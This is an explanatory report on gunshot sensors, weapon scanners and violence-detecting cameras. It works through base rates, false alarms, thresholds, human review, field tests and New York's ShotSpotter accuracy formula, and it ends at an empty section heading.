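# Automated threat detectors in use: what gunshot sensors, weapon scanners and violence-detecting cameras show about acting on proxies

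## How threat detectors work and why most of their alarms can be false

An automated threat detector pairs a sensor with software that searches sound, images or some other signal for signs of violence and alerts someone when it finds one. Police departments, schools, hospitals and stadiums, mostly in the United States, buy them hoping to learn about a gun or a fight sooner than a witness would report it. A microphone measures sound pressure, a walk-through scanner measures how an object disturbs an electromagnetic field, and a camera measures light. None of them measures danger, so the detectors rely on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one cares about. A loud impulsive sound is a proxy for a shooting, a dense metal object for a weapon, and the angle of a hand for an assault.

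### The three kinds

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones, usually on street lights or buildings. When a loud noise reaches several of them, software checks it against the acoustic signature of a gunshot and works out the location from the differences in arrival time, according to *Gunshot Detection*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The customers are mostly police departments and the cities that fund them. ShotSpotter is the largest system. Its maker, SoundThinking, told investors in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had over 170 customers and covered more than 1,100 square miles.

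Weapon detectors look for the weapon itself and come in two forms. Scanners at an entrance search for concealed weapons as people walk through. Evolv Express, for example, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields and software that judges an object by its material, size and shape. Evolv's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 lists schools, hospitals, stadiums, large workplaces and houses of worship among its customers. Camera systems, from companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes, analyze video from a building's existing surveillance cameras to find guns held in plain view. Schools are large buyers of both. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports Evolv's figure of 850,000 people screened a day in more than 1,500 school buildings and Omnilert's figure of more than 600 schools using its system.

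Video analytics for violence also runs on existing cameras, but it detects conduct, such as a fight, rather than weapons. Schools buy this too. Education Week (2025) describes a product from the company VOLT that scans a school's video feeds for "potential risks". Some companies, including VOLT, sell both this third kind of detector and the second kind, weapon detection.

### From sensor to encounter

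All three kinds of detector follow the same seven steps from sensor reading to encounter. A sensor takes a reading, which is a second of audio, a disturbance in the scanner's field or a video frame. Software turns the reading into a score, which is higher the more the reading resembles gunfire, a gun or a fight. The detector compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the detector sends an alert, a message to staff or police that a threat may be present. In human review, a person checks the recording or image before or after the alert goes out. In dispatch, somebody sends a guard or patrol car. The last step is the encounter, in which the guard or officer meets whoever is there.

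Vendors put human review at different points in the process. ShotSpotter's reviewers listen on headphones and decide whether a sound was gunfire before the police hear of it. VOLT's reviewers watch a few seconds of video before and after the flagged moment, then decide whether to tell the school or the authorities. In the camera systems that Undark describes, software forwards the image to a remote operations center, staff there validate it, and the alert goes automatically to local police. The whole process reportedly takes less than five seconds, which leaves staff very little time to look at the image. With an Evolv scanner, the review comes after the alert. A tablet shows a red box over the part of the body or bag that triggered the alert, and a guard searches there.

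A proxy becomes a trigger when a reading sets off an action, by rule or by habit, without fresh evidence of the danger itself. The guard's look into a backpack is also a triggered action, but it is a mild one, and it produces fresh evidence by showing whether the bag holds a gun. Officers have no such evidence when they draw their weapons because of a message reporting a gun, as police near Baltimore did in October 2025 over a crumpled Doritos bag. American law may encourage acting on alerts alone. Clarence Okoh, an attorney at the nonprofit TechTonic Justice, described the detectors to Undark as "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", meaning that an alert gives a school official or an officer legal grounds for a search.

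A real threat that produces no alert is a miss, and a harmless case that produces one is a false alarm. People counting false alarms often can't be sure that an alert was false. If police answering a gunshot alert find the remains of firecrackers, the alert is unfounded, meaning that it had a harmless cause. If they find no casings, victim or witness, it is unconfirmed. An unconfirmed alert may still be real, because a shooter can drive away and leave nothing behind. San Jose confirmed only 50% of 123 gunshot alerts from one pilot, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024), but the other half were not necessarily false.

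### What an alert is worth

Three numbers determine how many alerts are real. The base rate, b, is how often the real threat occurs among everything the detector examines. The detection rate, d, is the share of real threats that set off an alert. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. From these, Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the share of alerts that are real threats:

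precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the fraction of all cases that are real threats and set off an alert. The denominator adds the fraction that are harmless but also set off an alert.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 entries to a building involves a gun, and a scanner at the door catches 95% of guns but also raises an alert on 5% of harmless entries. Over 100,000 entries, it will flag, on average, 0.95 entries with a gun and about 5,000 without one. Its precision is 0.95 divided by about 5,001, or 0.019%, which means roughly one alert in 5,300 is real.

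The same result is more intuitive in terms of odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a gun by d/f, here 95/5, or 19. That is strong evidence, but it turns odds of 1 to 100,000 into only 19 to 100,000, so a gun is still very unlikely.

These numbers are all illustrative, but we can compare the base rate with real data. The US Transportation Security Administration screened more than 904 million people at airports in 2024 and found one firearm for every 135,383 of them, according to TSA (2025). That figure leaves out guns that screeners missed, and airline passengers know they will be screened, so the rate at a school or subway station could be higher or lower. The other two numbers are harder to estimate. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detectors work in schools or anywhere else.

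The argument is older than these products. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The paper opens with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Even a low rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%.

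Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited far more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to spot real events, and the same applies to detecting guns. In the scanner example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% moves the precision from 0.019% to 0.020%. To make half the alerts real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 105,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the fallacy persisted more than two decades later, and complained that the field had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate means.

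Whether a false alarm rate is low depends on what is being counted. A scanner checks people, while camera software checks individual frames. At ten frames a second, the software checks 864,000 frames a day, so a false alarm rate of one in a million per frame still produces nearly one false alarm per camera per day. A school district with a thousand cameras would get several hundred a day. Products can reduce this number by requiring the object to persist over several frames, but the volume of frames helps explain why camera companies pay people to review the images.

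### Two rates with nearly the same name

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which equals one minus the precision. In the scanner example, the false alarm rate is 5%, but 99.98% of alarms are false.

In 2024, New York City police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for a month and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gave a false positive "rate of 4.29%", which is 118 divided by all 2,749 scans. An opinion piece by a Hunter College student, on the site of the college's policy institute Roosevelt House, gave "a false positive rate of 90%" for the same pilot. That figure is 118 divided by the 130 alerts, so strictly it is the share of alerts that were false, not a false positive rate.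 Both calculations are correct, but a reader who saw only the 4.29% would think the scanners fairly accurate, while one who saw only the 90% would think them worthless.

The police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal blades or ordinary pocket knives of the kind that riders are allowed to carry. The precision was about 9% if every knife counts as a threat, and zero if only guns count.

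The first of these rates can hardly be calculated for gunshot sensors, because nobody knows how many harmless sounds a city makes in a year. SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* claims a "false positive rate" of 0.5%, so the denominator is most likely alerts or something close to them. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with a scanner's 5%, even though it looks ten times better, because the denominators differ.

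*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes one district where a detection system identified six real firearms and another where a similar system flagged a bag of chips. Finding six guns is valuable, but that count doesn't show how precise the system is unless we also know how many alerts the district had to work through to find them.

### When a weak alert still justifies action

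An alert can still be worth acting on at a precision of 0.02%, just as people buckle seat belts against less likely dangers. The decision depends on the burden of responding and the harm that could result from ignoring the alert.

Let p be the probability, after the alert, that the threat is real. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real threat. Acting wastes C whenever the case is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C. Ignoring the alert costs p × M on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, and solving for p gives the rule:

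act when p > C / (C + M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Elkan stresses that it can therefore be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

If ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending armed police to a harmless person, the rule justifies sending them only when the probability of a real gun is at least 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The scanner's alert gives a probability of 0.019%, about a fifth of that, so the alert alone does not justify an armed response. A bag search takes half a minute and is somewhat undignified for the student, so ignoring a real gun might be 100,000 times as bad as a needless search. The required probability then drops to about 0.001%, and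 the alert's 0.019% is about 19 times that, which justifies a search. The break-even ratio for this scanner is about 5,300 to 1.

The 0.001% bar for a bag check is also the base rate, so the benefit of searching every bag without a scanner would roughly equal the burden. The scanner helps mostly by letting guards leave alone the 95% of visitors who don't set off an alert. Each of them has about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of carrying a gun, well below any of these bars.

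Nobody has measured C or M, so the ratios above are illustrative, like the rest of the numbers. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Undark that people usually defend these systems by asking what the harm is if they can prevent one school shooting. That argument implicitly sets C to zero, which lowers the bar for acting to zero, so every alert justifies every action. She answers that the harm includes the feeling of being under surveillance and the money that the school could have spent on something that works better. For an armed response, C also includes the chance that an officer shoots someone who was holding a snack.

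M is also easy to inflate. It is the difference between what happens if one ignores a real threat and what happens if one acts on it, not the total harm from a shooting. Elkan warns that all the costs in such a calculation need the same baseline, and shows that the costs in a widely used dataset on bank loans break this rule. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots within 17 seconds. A police dispatch that began with the first shot could have changed very little of that, however accurate the alert, so M for that dispatch is much smaller than the value of the lives at stake. M for a bag check at the door would have been much larger.

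The rule also shows how human review can help. Suppose that reviewers confirm 90% of real guns and reject 99% of harmless images. Of 5,000 false alarms, about 50 survive, along with an average of 0.86 real guns, so precision rises from 0.019% to about 1.7%. That exceeds the 0.1% threshold for a police response, though 58 of every 59 dispatches would still find nothing. If reviewers see only the same blurry picture as the software, an object that fooled the software has a fair chance of fooling them too, and the gain will be smaller. Opening the bag avoids this problem because it provides information the software didn't have.

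Collecting more evidence before acting is a common remedy in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting is more dangerous when the suspect may be holding a rifle than when the suspect is a user account, which is why vendors of gun detection compete on speed.

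### Moving the threshold

Scores for harmless and dangerous objects overlap, so a three-ring binder can score higher than a small pistol. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some harmless objects will score above it and some weapons below it, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Evolv's customers can change the sensitivity from a web portal or a phone app. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), school safety consultant Kenneth Trump says that turning the sensitivity down makes the false alarms go away, but the school then risks missing guns and knives.

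The table below uses invented settings for one scanner, over 10 million entries that include 100 guns. C is the harm done by one false alarm. It depends on the action the alarm triggers, so it is much larger in the police column than in the bag-check column.

| Threshold | Guns caught | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Total cost, police response (M = 1,000 C) | Total cost, bag check (M = 100,000 C) |
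|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 30 | 50,000 | 0.14% | 80,000 C | 3,050,000 C |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 5 | 500,000 | 0.02% | 505,000 C | 1,000,000 C |
| Low | 99% | 25% | 1 | 2,500,000 | 0.004% | 2,501,000 C | 2,600,000 C |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | none | 100,000 C | 10,000,000 C |

If every alert brings armed police, the middle setting is five times worse than having no scanner, and only the high threshold is better than having none, by a modest margin. If every alert brings a bag check, the middle setting is the best of the four options. The right threshold therefore depends on what the people at the door will do after an alert, and a school that changes its response without changing the scanner's sensitivity will probably have a setting that doesn't suit the response.

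Schools have had to trade missed weapons against false alarms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in 2024 that an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing in October 2022. School officials turned the sensitivity up, and the false alarm rate went to 50%, which Gizmodo reported as a doubling. The FTC's announcement does not say 50% of what. If it meant half of all alerts, the other half would have been real weapons, and an ordinary school doesn't have that many. The figure almost certainly means that the scanner falsely flagged half the students who walked through.

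People can also misread a detector's score, because it often looks like a probability. Suppose a developer trains a camera model on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and the model gives an image a score of 0.9. Among pictures like those in the training set, 90% of images with that score would show a gun. But if only 1 in 100,000 images shows a gun where the camera is used, the probability drops to 0.009%, according to Elkan's formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate. An officer who sees "90%" on a screen and reads it as the chance of a gun would overestimate that chance by a factor of ten thousand.

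### People respond to the detector

The values of d and f, treated as fixed so far, drift once people know the machine is there, starting with the staff who respond to its alarms. Axelsson concluded from research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills that most operators will have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alerts are false. Axelsson also repeats old security lore that a burglar should try the alarmed door during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A guard who has opened 5,000 harmless bags searches the next one less carefully than the first, and scanner specifications do not include the resulting misses.

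The people a detector is meant to catch also adapt to it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems aim at it. Axelsson expected something similar in computer security, because vendors could not keep their detection signatures secret after selling the product, and the more capable intruders would vary their methods to avoid detection. In a large US military-funded test that Axelsson's paper reviews, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

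People can evade scanners in much cruder ways. Blad reports that in 2025 a student shot and wounded four people at a Dallas high school with metal detectors at its entrance, after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. The report doesn't establish whether he chose that door because of the detectors, but they screened only what came through the front. Institutions can also manipulate the measure. A district that judges its scanner by the number of false alarms can quickly bring that number close to zero by turning the sensitivity down.

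## How gunshot detection turns a sound into a police alert

SoundThinking aims to alert police within about a minute of a gunshot. In that minute, its ShotSpotter sensors pick up the bang, software calculates where it came from and checks whether it resembles gunfire, and an employee listens to the recording. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), written by the company's own engineers, gives the most detailed public account of the technical steps. The company may have changed parts of the system since then.

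### Picking up the bang

The company puts its sensors on rooftops and utility poles, typically 2 to 12 per square kilometer, with more where buildings are close together or traffic is loud. Each sensor is a small computer with a microphone, a GPS receiver and a cellular connection.

A gun makes its noise when hot gas bursts out of the barrel. On an open range this muzzle blast lasts about two thousandths of a second. In a city the sound bounces off walls and bends around corners, so a sensor several streets away receives a smeared version with echoes that may last for seconds.

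The sensor's software detects sudden jumps in loudness by comparing, at every moment, the next 50 milliseconds of sound with the previous 50. It records the arrival of a pulse where the jump is largest, provided the jump is big enough. It then measures the power, shape and frequencies of the next quarter of a second and sends the measurements to a central server. Calhoun and colleagues concede that the criteria for a plausible muzzle blast "must necessarily be broad", because a real one may have lost much of its energy before reaching the sensor.

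### Working out where it came from

Sound travels at about 343 meters per second at 20°C. Because the time of the shot is unknown, distances have to be calculated from the differences between arrival times at several sensors rather than from a single arrival time.

Take an invented rectangle, 840 meters from west to east and 770 meters from south to north, with a sensor at each corner. Sensor A is in the southwest, B in the southeast, C in the northwest and D in the northeast. A bang reaches A first, C 0.321 seconds later and B 0.816 seconds after A. Multiplying by 343 shows that the source is 110 meters farther from C than from A, and 280 meters farther from B than from A. If the source is x meters east and y meters north of A, at a distance r from it, then:

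x² + y² = r²

(x − 840)² + y² = (r + 280)²

x² + (y − 770)² = (r + 110)²

Subtracting the top equation from each of the others removes the squared terms and leaves x = 373.3 − r/3 and y = 377.1 − r/7. Putting these into the top equation gives a quadratic whose only positive solution is r = 400. The bang occurred 240 meters east and 320 meters north of A, about 1.17 seconds before A picked it up.

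If a building blocks the direct path to C, and C receives only an echo that arrives a tenth of a second late, the same three equations give a point about 21 meters from the true one. The error can't be detected from those equations alone, but checking the result against sensor D reveals it. A bang from the wrong point would reach D 1.087 seconds after it reached A, but the measured delay is 1.020 seconds.

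With four sensors, the software can detect that an arrival time is wrong but not which one. With five or more, it can identify the wrong time and drop it. ShotSpotter searches for the largest set of pulses that fit a single source, which excludes most echoes because each sensor receives a different pattern of them. In the data that Calhoun and colleagues published, no pulse in a set is off by more than 40 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel about 14 meters. The sensors time a clean pulse to about a tenth of a millisecond, or 3 centimeters of travel, so most of the error comes from the route the sound took rather than from the clocks.

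ShotSpotter also uses the angle at which sound reaches a sensor, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Each angle gives a line on the map, and the lines from two sensors cross at the source. The angles can help when the arrival times fit two different places.

ShotSpotter acts on a sound only if enough sensors pick it up. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* puts the minimum at four. A higher minimum filters out noises that carry only a block or two, such as hammering, but also misses faint shots.

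### Deciding what it was

The software can locate a firecracker as well as a gun, so it also has to distinguish gunfire from other loud, sudden sounds. Fireworks are the hardest case because they are also small explosions with an abrupt start, and the inspector general notes that the company acknowledges they can cause false positives. Cars backfire when fuel explodes in the exhaust, and construction produces sharp knocks, sometimes in quick series like shots from a semi-automatic pistol. These sounds may be easy to tell from gunfire up close, but walls and echoes over several hundred meters blur the differences. Wired reported that when San Jose tried a rival system from Flock Safety, the city traced 34% of the alerts to harmless sounds, including fireworks, backfiring cars and construction.

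Knowing the height of a sound would help identify fireworks that burst in the air, but most of the sensors sit at similar heights, so they estimate the source's height poorly. In the company's own test, the typical error in height was about 18 meters.

ShotSpotter's software converts a sound into images to classify it. For each of the two sensors nearest the source, it takes two seconds of audio and draws a mosaic of 19 tiles. Some tiles show the waveform and its frequencies, and others show which sensors detected the sound and where they are. ResNet, an image-recognition network, scores the two mosaics, and the software combines the scores in a way that minimizes missed gunshots. This lets through more harmless bangs, which human reviewers have to catch.

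Some of the tiles show the time, the location of recent incidents nearby and counts of recent incidents, rather than anything about the sound. Using them is reasonable in principle, because a bang is more likely to be gunfire where guns are fired often. But the system's own incident records are an unreliable measure of that base rate. If the network learned to rely on them, a run of false alarms on one block could make it more likely to classify the next firecracker there as gunfire. Calhoun and colleagues don't fully describe the mosaic in the paper, so outsiders can't tell how much these tiles affect the classification.

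The training data has a similar weakness. The network learned from field recordings labeled by human reviewers, and for the vast majority, nobody had shell casings or video to check the labels against. Calhoun and colleagues expect some labels to be wrong. The network therefore predicts what a reviewer would call gunfire, which is a proxy for whether a gun was fired.

### The people who listen

In its early years, ShotSpotter left it to the police to listen to the recordings. Dispatchers in Redwood City, California, where the first sensors were installed in 1996, could play back six seconds of sound and judge whether it was gunfire. The company added its own reviewers in 2011. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said in a 2013 hearing that it had been known to give false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen".

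The reviewers work around the clock in Washington, D.C., and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many are former soldiers or police officers, and the company also likes to hire musicians. They train on hundreds of recordings of gunfire, and some visit rifle ranges. The Associated Press learned how they decide whether a sound is gunfire from a confidential 19-page company document. A Chicago court had released the document from a protective order after the company argued for more than a year that it was a trade secret.

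A reviewer has less than a minute to listen to the audio, look at a picture of it and assess the software's finding. The document instructs reviewers to check for the rhythm of gunshots and for a picture shaped like "a sideways Christmas tree", and to consider whether they feel "100% certainty". They may also let compelling audio override all the other characteristics. If the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire, the alert goes out, sometimes with a note that the audio suggests several shooters or an automatic weapon.

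A demand for complete certainty is only as strict as the person applying it. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the document for the Associated Press, said that some recordings are just a "ping, ping, ping" and that listeners can convince themselves they hear a gun. Other experts told the Associated Press that the time pressure could make reviewers more likely to call a sound gunfire. SoundThinking's Tom Chittum responded that data from millions of incidents proves that human review adds accuracy and consistency.

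The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. That rate doesn't show whether the reviewers improve on the software, because it would be the same whether they were correcting its errors or adding their own. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, co-wrote a 2022 study in which a voice-recognition system identified voices better than any of the human listeners did. He told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the same holds for gunshots and that the company should run the validation to find out. This would mean giving reviewers a mix of gunshot and firecracker recordings of known origin and comparing their answers with the software's.

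In a well-known 2020 case, Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a man in his car, partly on ShotSpotter evidence. The software had labeled the sound a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The reviewer may have been right, since the man had been shot and 98% is a score rather than a measured probability. But the company's written guidance includes no way to check the reviewer's decision afterward except listening to the sound again.

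Police can also influence the label. According to the legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026), Greene testified in two criminal cases that the company changes classifications "per the instruction of the customer" and that police ask it to search for additional sounds on a "semiregular basis".

The Associated Press' *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* reports that Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, has called its use of AI "not really relevant" to questions about errors, because people look at and listen to every gunshot before it is published. Human review adds a trained listener but no second recording. The sensor discards its original audio after the first round of processing and keeps a reduced version, without anything above 6 kilohertz, for 30 hours.

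### Why real shots go missing

Detection can fail at any of these steps. Highway embankments and sound walls may weaken the sound until too few sensors pick it up. Wind bends sound upward on the upwind side, leaving a zone near the ground where a shot is undetectable. Thunder, rain and high wind can drown out gunfire, according to Mares (2022), a guide for police also called *Gunshot Detection*. Muzzle blasts are also louder in front of the gun than behind it, so detection depends partly on where the gun is pointed.

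ShotSpotter's sensors are outdoors. In a letter to New York City's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) presents this as an advantage over 911 callers, who are usually indoors and often can't tell where a shot came from. Outdoor placement also means that the sound of a shot fired inside an apartment has to pass through the walls before any sensor can pick it up.

Even when a sound reached enough sensors, ShotSpotter discarded the incident if no sensor registered at least 73 decibels, a cutoff that Calhoun and colleagues themselves call arbitrary.

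Suppressors cause misses in the same way. A suppressor is a tube on the muzzle that quiets the blast by letting the gas expand and cool before it escapes. Suppose one reduces the sound by 25 decibels. In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a sensor that could barely detect the unsuppressed pistol at 800 meters would now have to be within about 45 meters. At 8 per square kilometer, sensors are roughly 350 meters apart. Usually at most one would detect the shot, and a single sensor can't locate it from arrival times.

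### Tests with real gunfire

The obvious way to measure how many gunshots a detector misses is to fire guns at known places and times. *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999) describes such a test, which researchers led from the University of Cincinnati ran in Redwood City in June 1997. ShotSpotter had eight sensors there, covering about a square mile. The researchers randomly selected the weapon, the number of rounds and the location, choosing locations from places where people had reported gunfire. The police dispatch commander wanted the system to require three sensors to register a sound instead of four, to make sure it caught the shots.

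The system announced 24 of 31 shooting events (9 of 10 with a shotgun, 10 of 13 with a pistol and 5 of 8 with an MP5 submachine gun). That is 77%, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 89%. The system located 26 events, with a median error of 25 feet, presumably including a couple that it didn't report as gunfire. The guns fired blanks, which sound different from live rounds, so the researchers expected better results with real ammunition.

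Dallas tried a competing system called SECURES for two months in 1996, with 86 sensors in one square mile. *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems* (Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues, 1999) reports that SECURES produced 188 alerts while residents made 49 calls about gunfire. Because Dallas did not permit test shots, nobody could say how much of the difference was unreported gunfire and how much was false alarms.

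In the Pittsburgh test behind the company's paper, police fired live ammunition from three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places in December 2018. They fired 324 shots, some singly and some in bursts of three, and the company counted each single shot or burst as one incident. ShotSpotter detected all 162 incidents and located 96.9% of them within 25 meters. It missed three individual shots at a playing field in a valley, but these didn't lower the detection rate because they were part of bursts that counted as detected. Calhoun and colleagues then recalculated the locations using random subsets of the sensors. With six sensors, the system located about 96% of incidents within 15 meters.

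These are strong results, and anyone can recheck the locations because the company published the data. But the test conditions were favorable, whether by choice or by chance. The night was still, the trees were bare, the sensors were unusually close together, and most nearby buildings were houses of one to three stories. The paper did not examine the effect of wind. Everyone who wrote it worked for the company and owned part of it.

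A more basic limit of any live-fire test is that it measures how many gunshots a detector catches but not how often it mistakes harmless sounds for gunshots. A detector that labeled every bang a gunshot would also have detected 100% of the incidents in Pittsburgh. The results also cannot be compared directly with the 90% accuracy that New York's contract requires, because that figure depends on what police report back.

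*Research Findings*, from the campaign group End Police Surveillance, which opposes the technology, asserts that nobody has ever studied how easily ShotSpotter mistakes harmless noises for gunshots. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, a law review article (Max, 2023), also calls the method untested, including the work of its human examiners. Yet tests of gunshot detectors generally include simulated false alarms such as nail guns and popped balloons, according to the Purdue Research Foundation, which also describes testing as loud, disruptive and liable to cause panic.

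The experiment would have to be large, however. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 harmless bangs trigger an alert, a tester would have to make about 300 in a row without triggering one. The bangs would also have to be the kinds a neighborhood really produces, at realistic distances. Purdue researchers have developed a quieter method that plays encoded sounds above the range of human hearing. This should show whether the sensors are working, but probably not whether the system can tell a firecracker from a pistol.

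*Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026) still found "remarkably little" public information about ShotSpotter's internal design or independently verified accuracy. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's independent *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) examined 18 months of alerts, 911 calls and police responses in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Such records are useful for judging alerts, but they can't reveal shots that neither a sensor nor a caller reported.

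*A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026), the newest hardware test, covers a research prototype rather than a product on sale. Where echoes were heavy, an existing detection method produced up to three false alarms per sound, each an echo that the software took for another sound. A new method that suppresses echoes produced one false alarm in the whole test, with an accuracy of about 97%. Because only echoes counted as false alarms, this result doesn't address fireworks either.

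### Other systems

ShotSpotter's competitors differ mainly in where the sound is classified and who listens to it. FireFLY, from Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies, also uses machine learning to classify bangs, but it gives police the audio in near-real time to listen to themselves. Phoenix owns 291 FireFLY sensors and renewed its subscription in December 2026 (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). Most published evaluations cover ShotSpotter, so a city choosing FireFLY has even less evidence to judge it by.

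Acoem's ATD system detects and classifies the sound on the device itself and can turn a camera toward the source, according to the company's announcement in Security Today's *Acoem Showcases New AI Model and On-Premises Cadence Software* (2025). On-device processing saves time and money, but a device working alone can't check its reading against sensors several streets away, which is how ShotSpotter rejects echoes. Mares puts the delay at a few seconds for fully automated systems and about a minute for those with human reviewers.

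Alarm.com sells the SDS sensor, which it describes as a smoke alarm for gunfire. The US military has used it since 2005 to detect snipers. At a demonstration in Chicago covered by CBS News, the sensor ignored a popping balloon, a nail gun and a slapper prop, but a prop gun with a muzzle flash set it off. The demonstration included few harmless sounds. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, and in November 2026 it was revising its plan for another test of gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

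## How accurate gunshot alerts are, by contract, vendor and audit

SoundThinking's contract with New York City sets a 90% accuracy target for ShotSpotter, and the company advertises 97% accuracy across all its customers. City auditors found that police could confirm a shooting after only 13% of the alerts they received in one month. All three numbers can be right because they measure different things. Most of the gap comes from differences in how people count alerts that nobody can verify.

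### New York's contract

The target took effect in March 2022. ShotSpotter has to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it within 25 meters. Shots from suppressed guns don't count, nor do rounds of .25 caliber or smaller. Each borough gets a monthly score, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, gives the formula:

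score = published / (published + missed + false negatives)

Published incidents are the alerts the company sent to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting the system didn't detect. A false negative is a shooting the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. If every alert were real, and the police learned of every shot that produced no alert, the score would equal the detection rate.

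The formula counts every published alert as a success, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in January 2022, shortly before the target took effect, ShotSpotter had 102 published incidents, 18 missed incidents and 2 false negatives (shootings it dismissed). That gives a score of 102/122, or 84%. Another 78 alerts would have raised the score to 180/200, which meets the 90% target, even if all 78 were firecrackers. A borough reaches the target when it has at least nine published alerts for every shooting that ShotSpotter missed or dismissed.

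Manhattan's actual scores show how much the number of alerts affects the score. In April 2022 ShotSpotter missed 21 shootings there, one more than in January, yet its score rose to 88% because it sent 149 alerts, 47 more than in January. If the additional alerts were gunfire, the score rose because ShotSpotter caught a larger share of the shootings. If they were firecrackers, the score rose even though ShotSpotter performed worse.

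When a reviewer is unsure about a sound, sending an alert raises the score whether or not the sound was a gunshot, but dismissing it lowers the score if police later find that it was one. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) calls this "a significant incentive to over-report".

None of this is evidence that the company padded its alerts, and its Manhattan record is weak evidence that it didn't. The company fell short of 90% there in 8 months of 2022. In December, 19 more alerts would have brought it to 90%, and a company padding its numbers would probably have issued them.

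The penalties were also small. The company owes a credit only if a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, and the credit is two weeks of that borough's fees, or $23,173 for Manhattan. Manhattan scored 83% in May 2024, but the company owed no penalty because April and June were both at 92%. Penalties from April 2022 through June 2024 came to $90,756, according to figures that SoundThinking sent the comptroller. That is about half a percent of the subscription fees for the period. A high score is presumably worth more to the company as advertising than as a way to avoid penalties.

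SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) says it is "absolutely false" that the company is not contractually liable for false alerts. New York's performance formula does not include such a liability, though contracts in other cities may.

The official rate also counts a shooting as missed only if police confirm it, but counts an alert as a success without confirmation. In July 2022, police confirmed 20% of ShotSpotter's alerts citywide. If the same share held in Manhattan, about 19 of its 95 alerts that month were confirmed shootings. Police confirmed another 18 shootings there that produced no alert. Counting only confirmed shootings, ShotSpotter would have detected about 19 of 37, or 51%, rather than the official 84%. This is a rough estimate, because Manhattan's confirmation rate may have differed from the citywide rate.

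### The 97% figure

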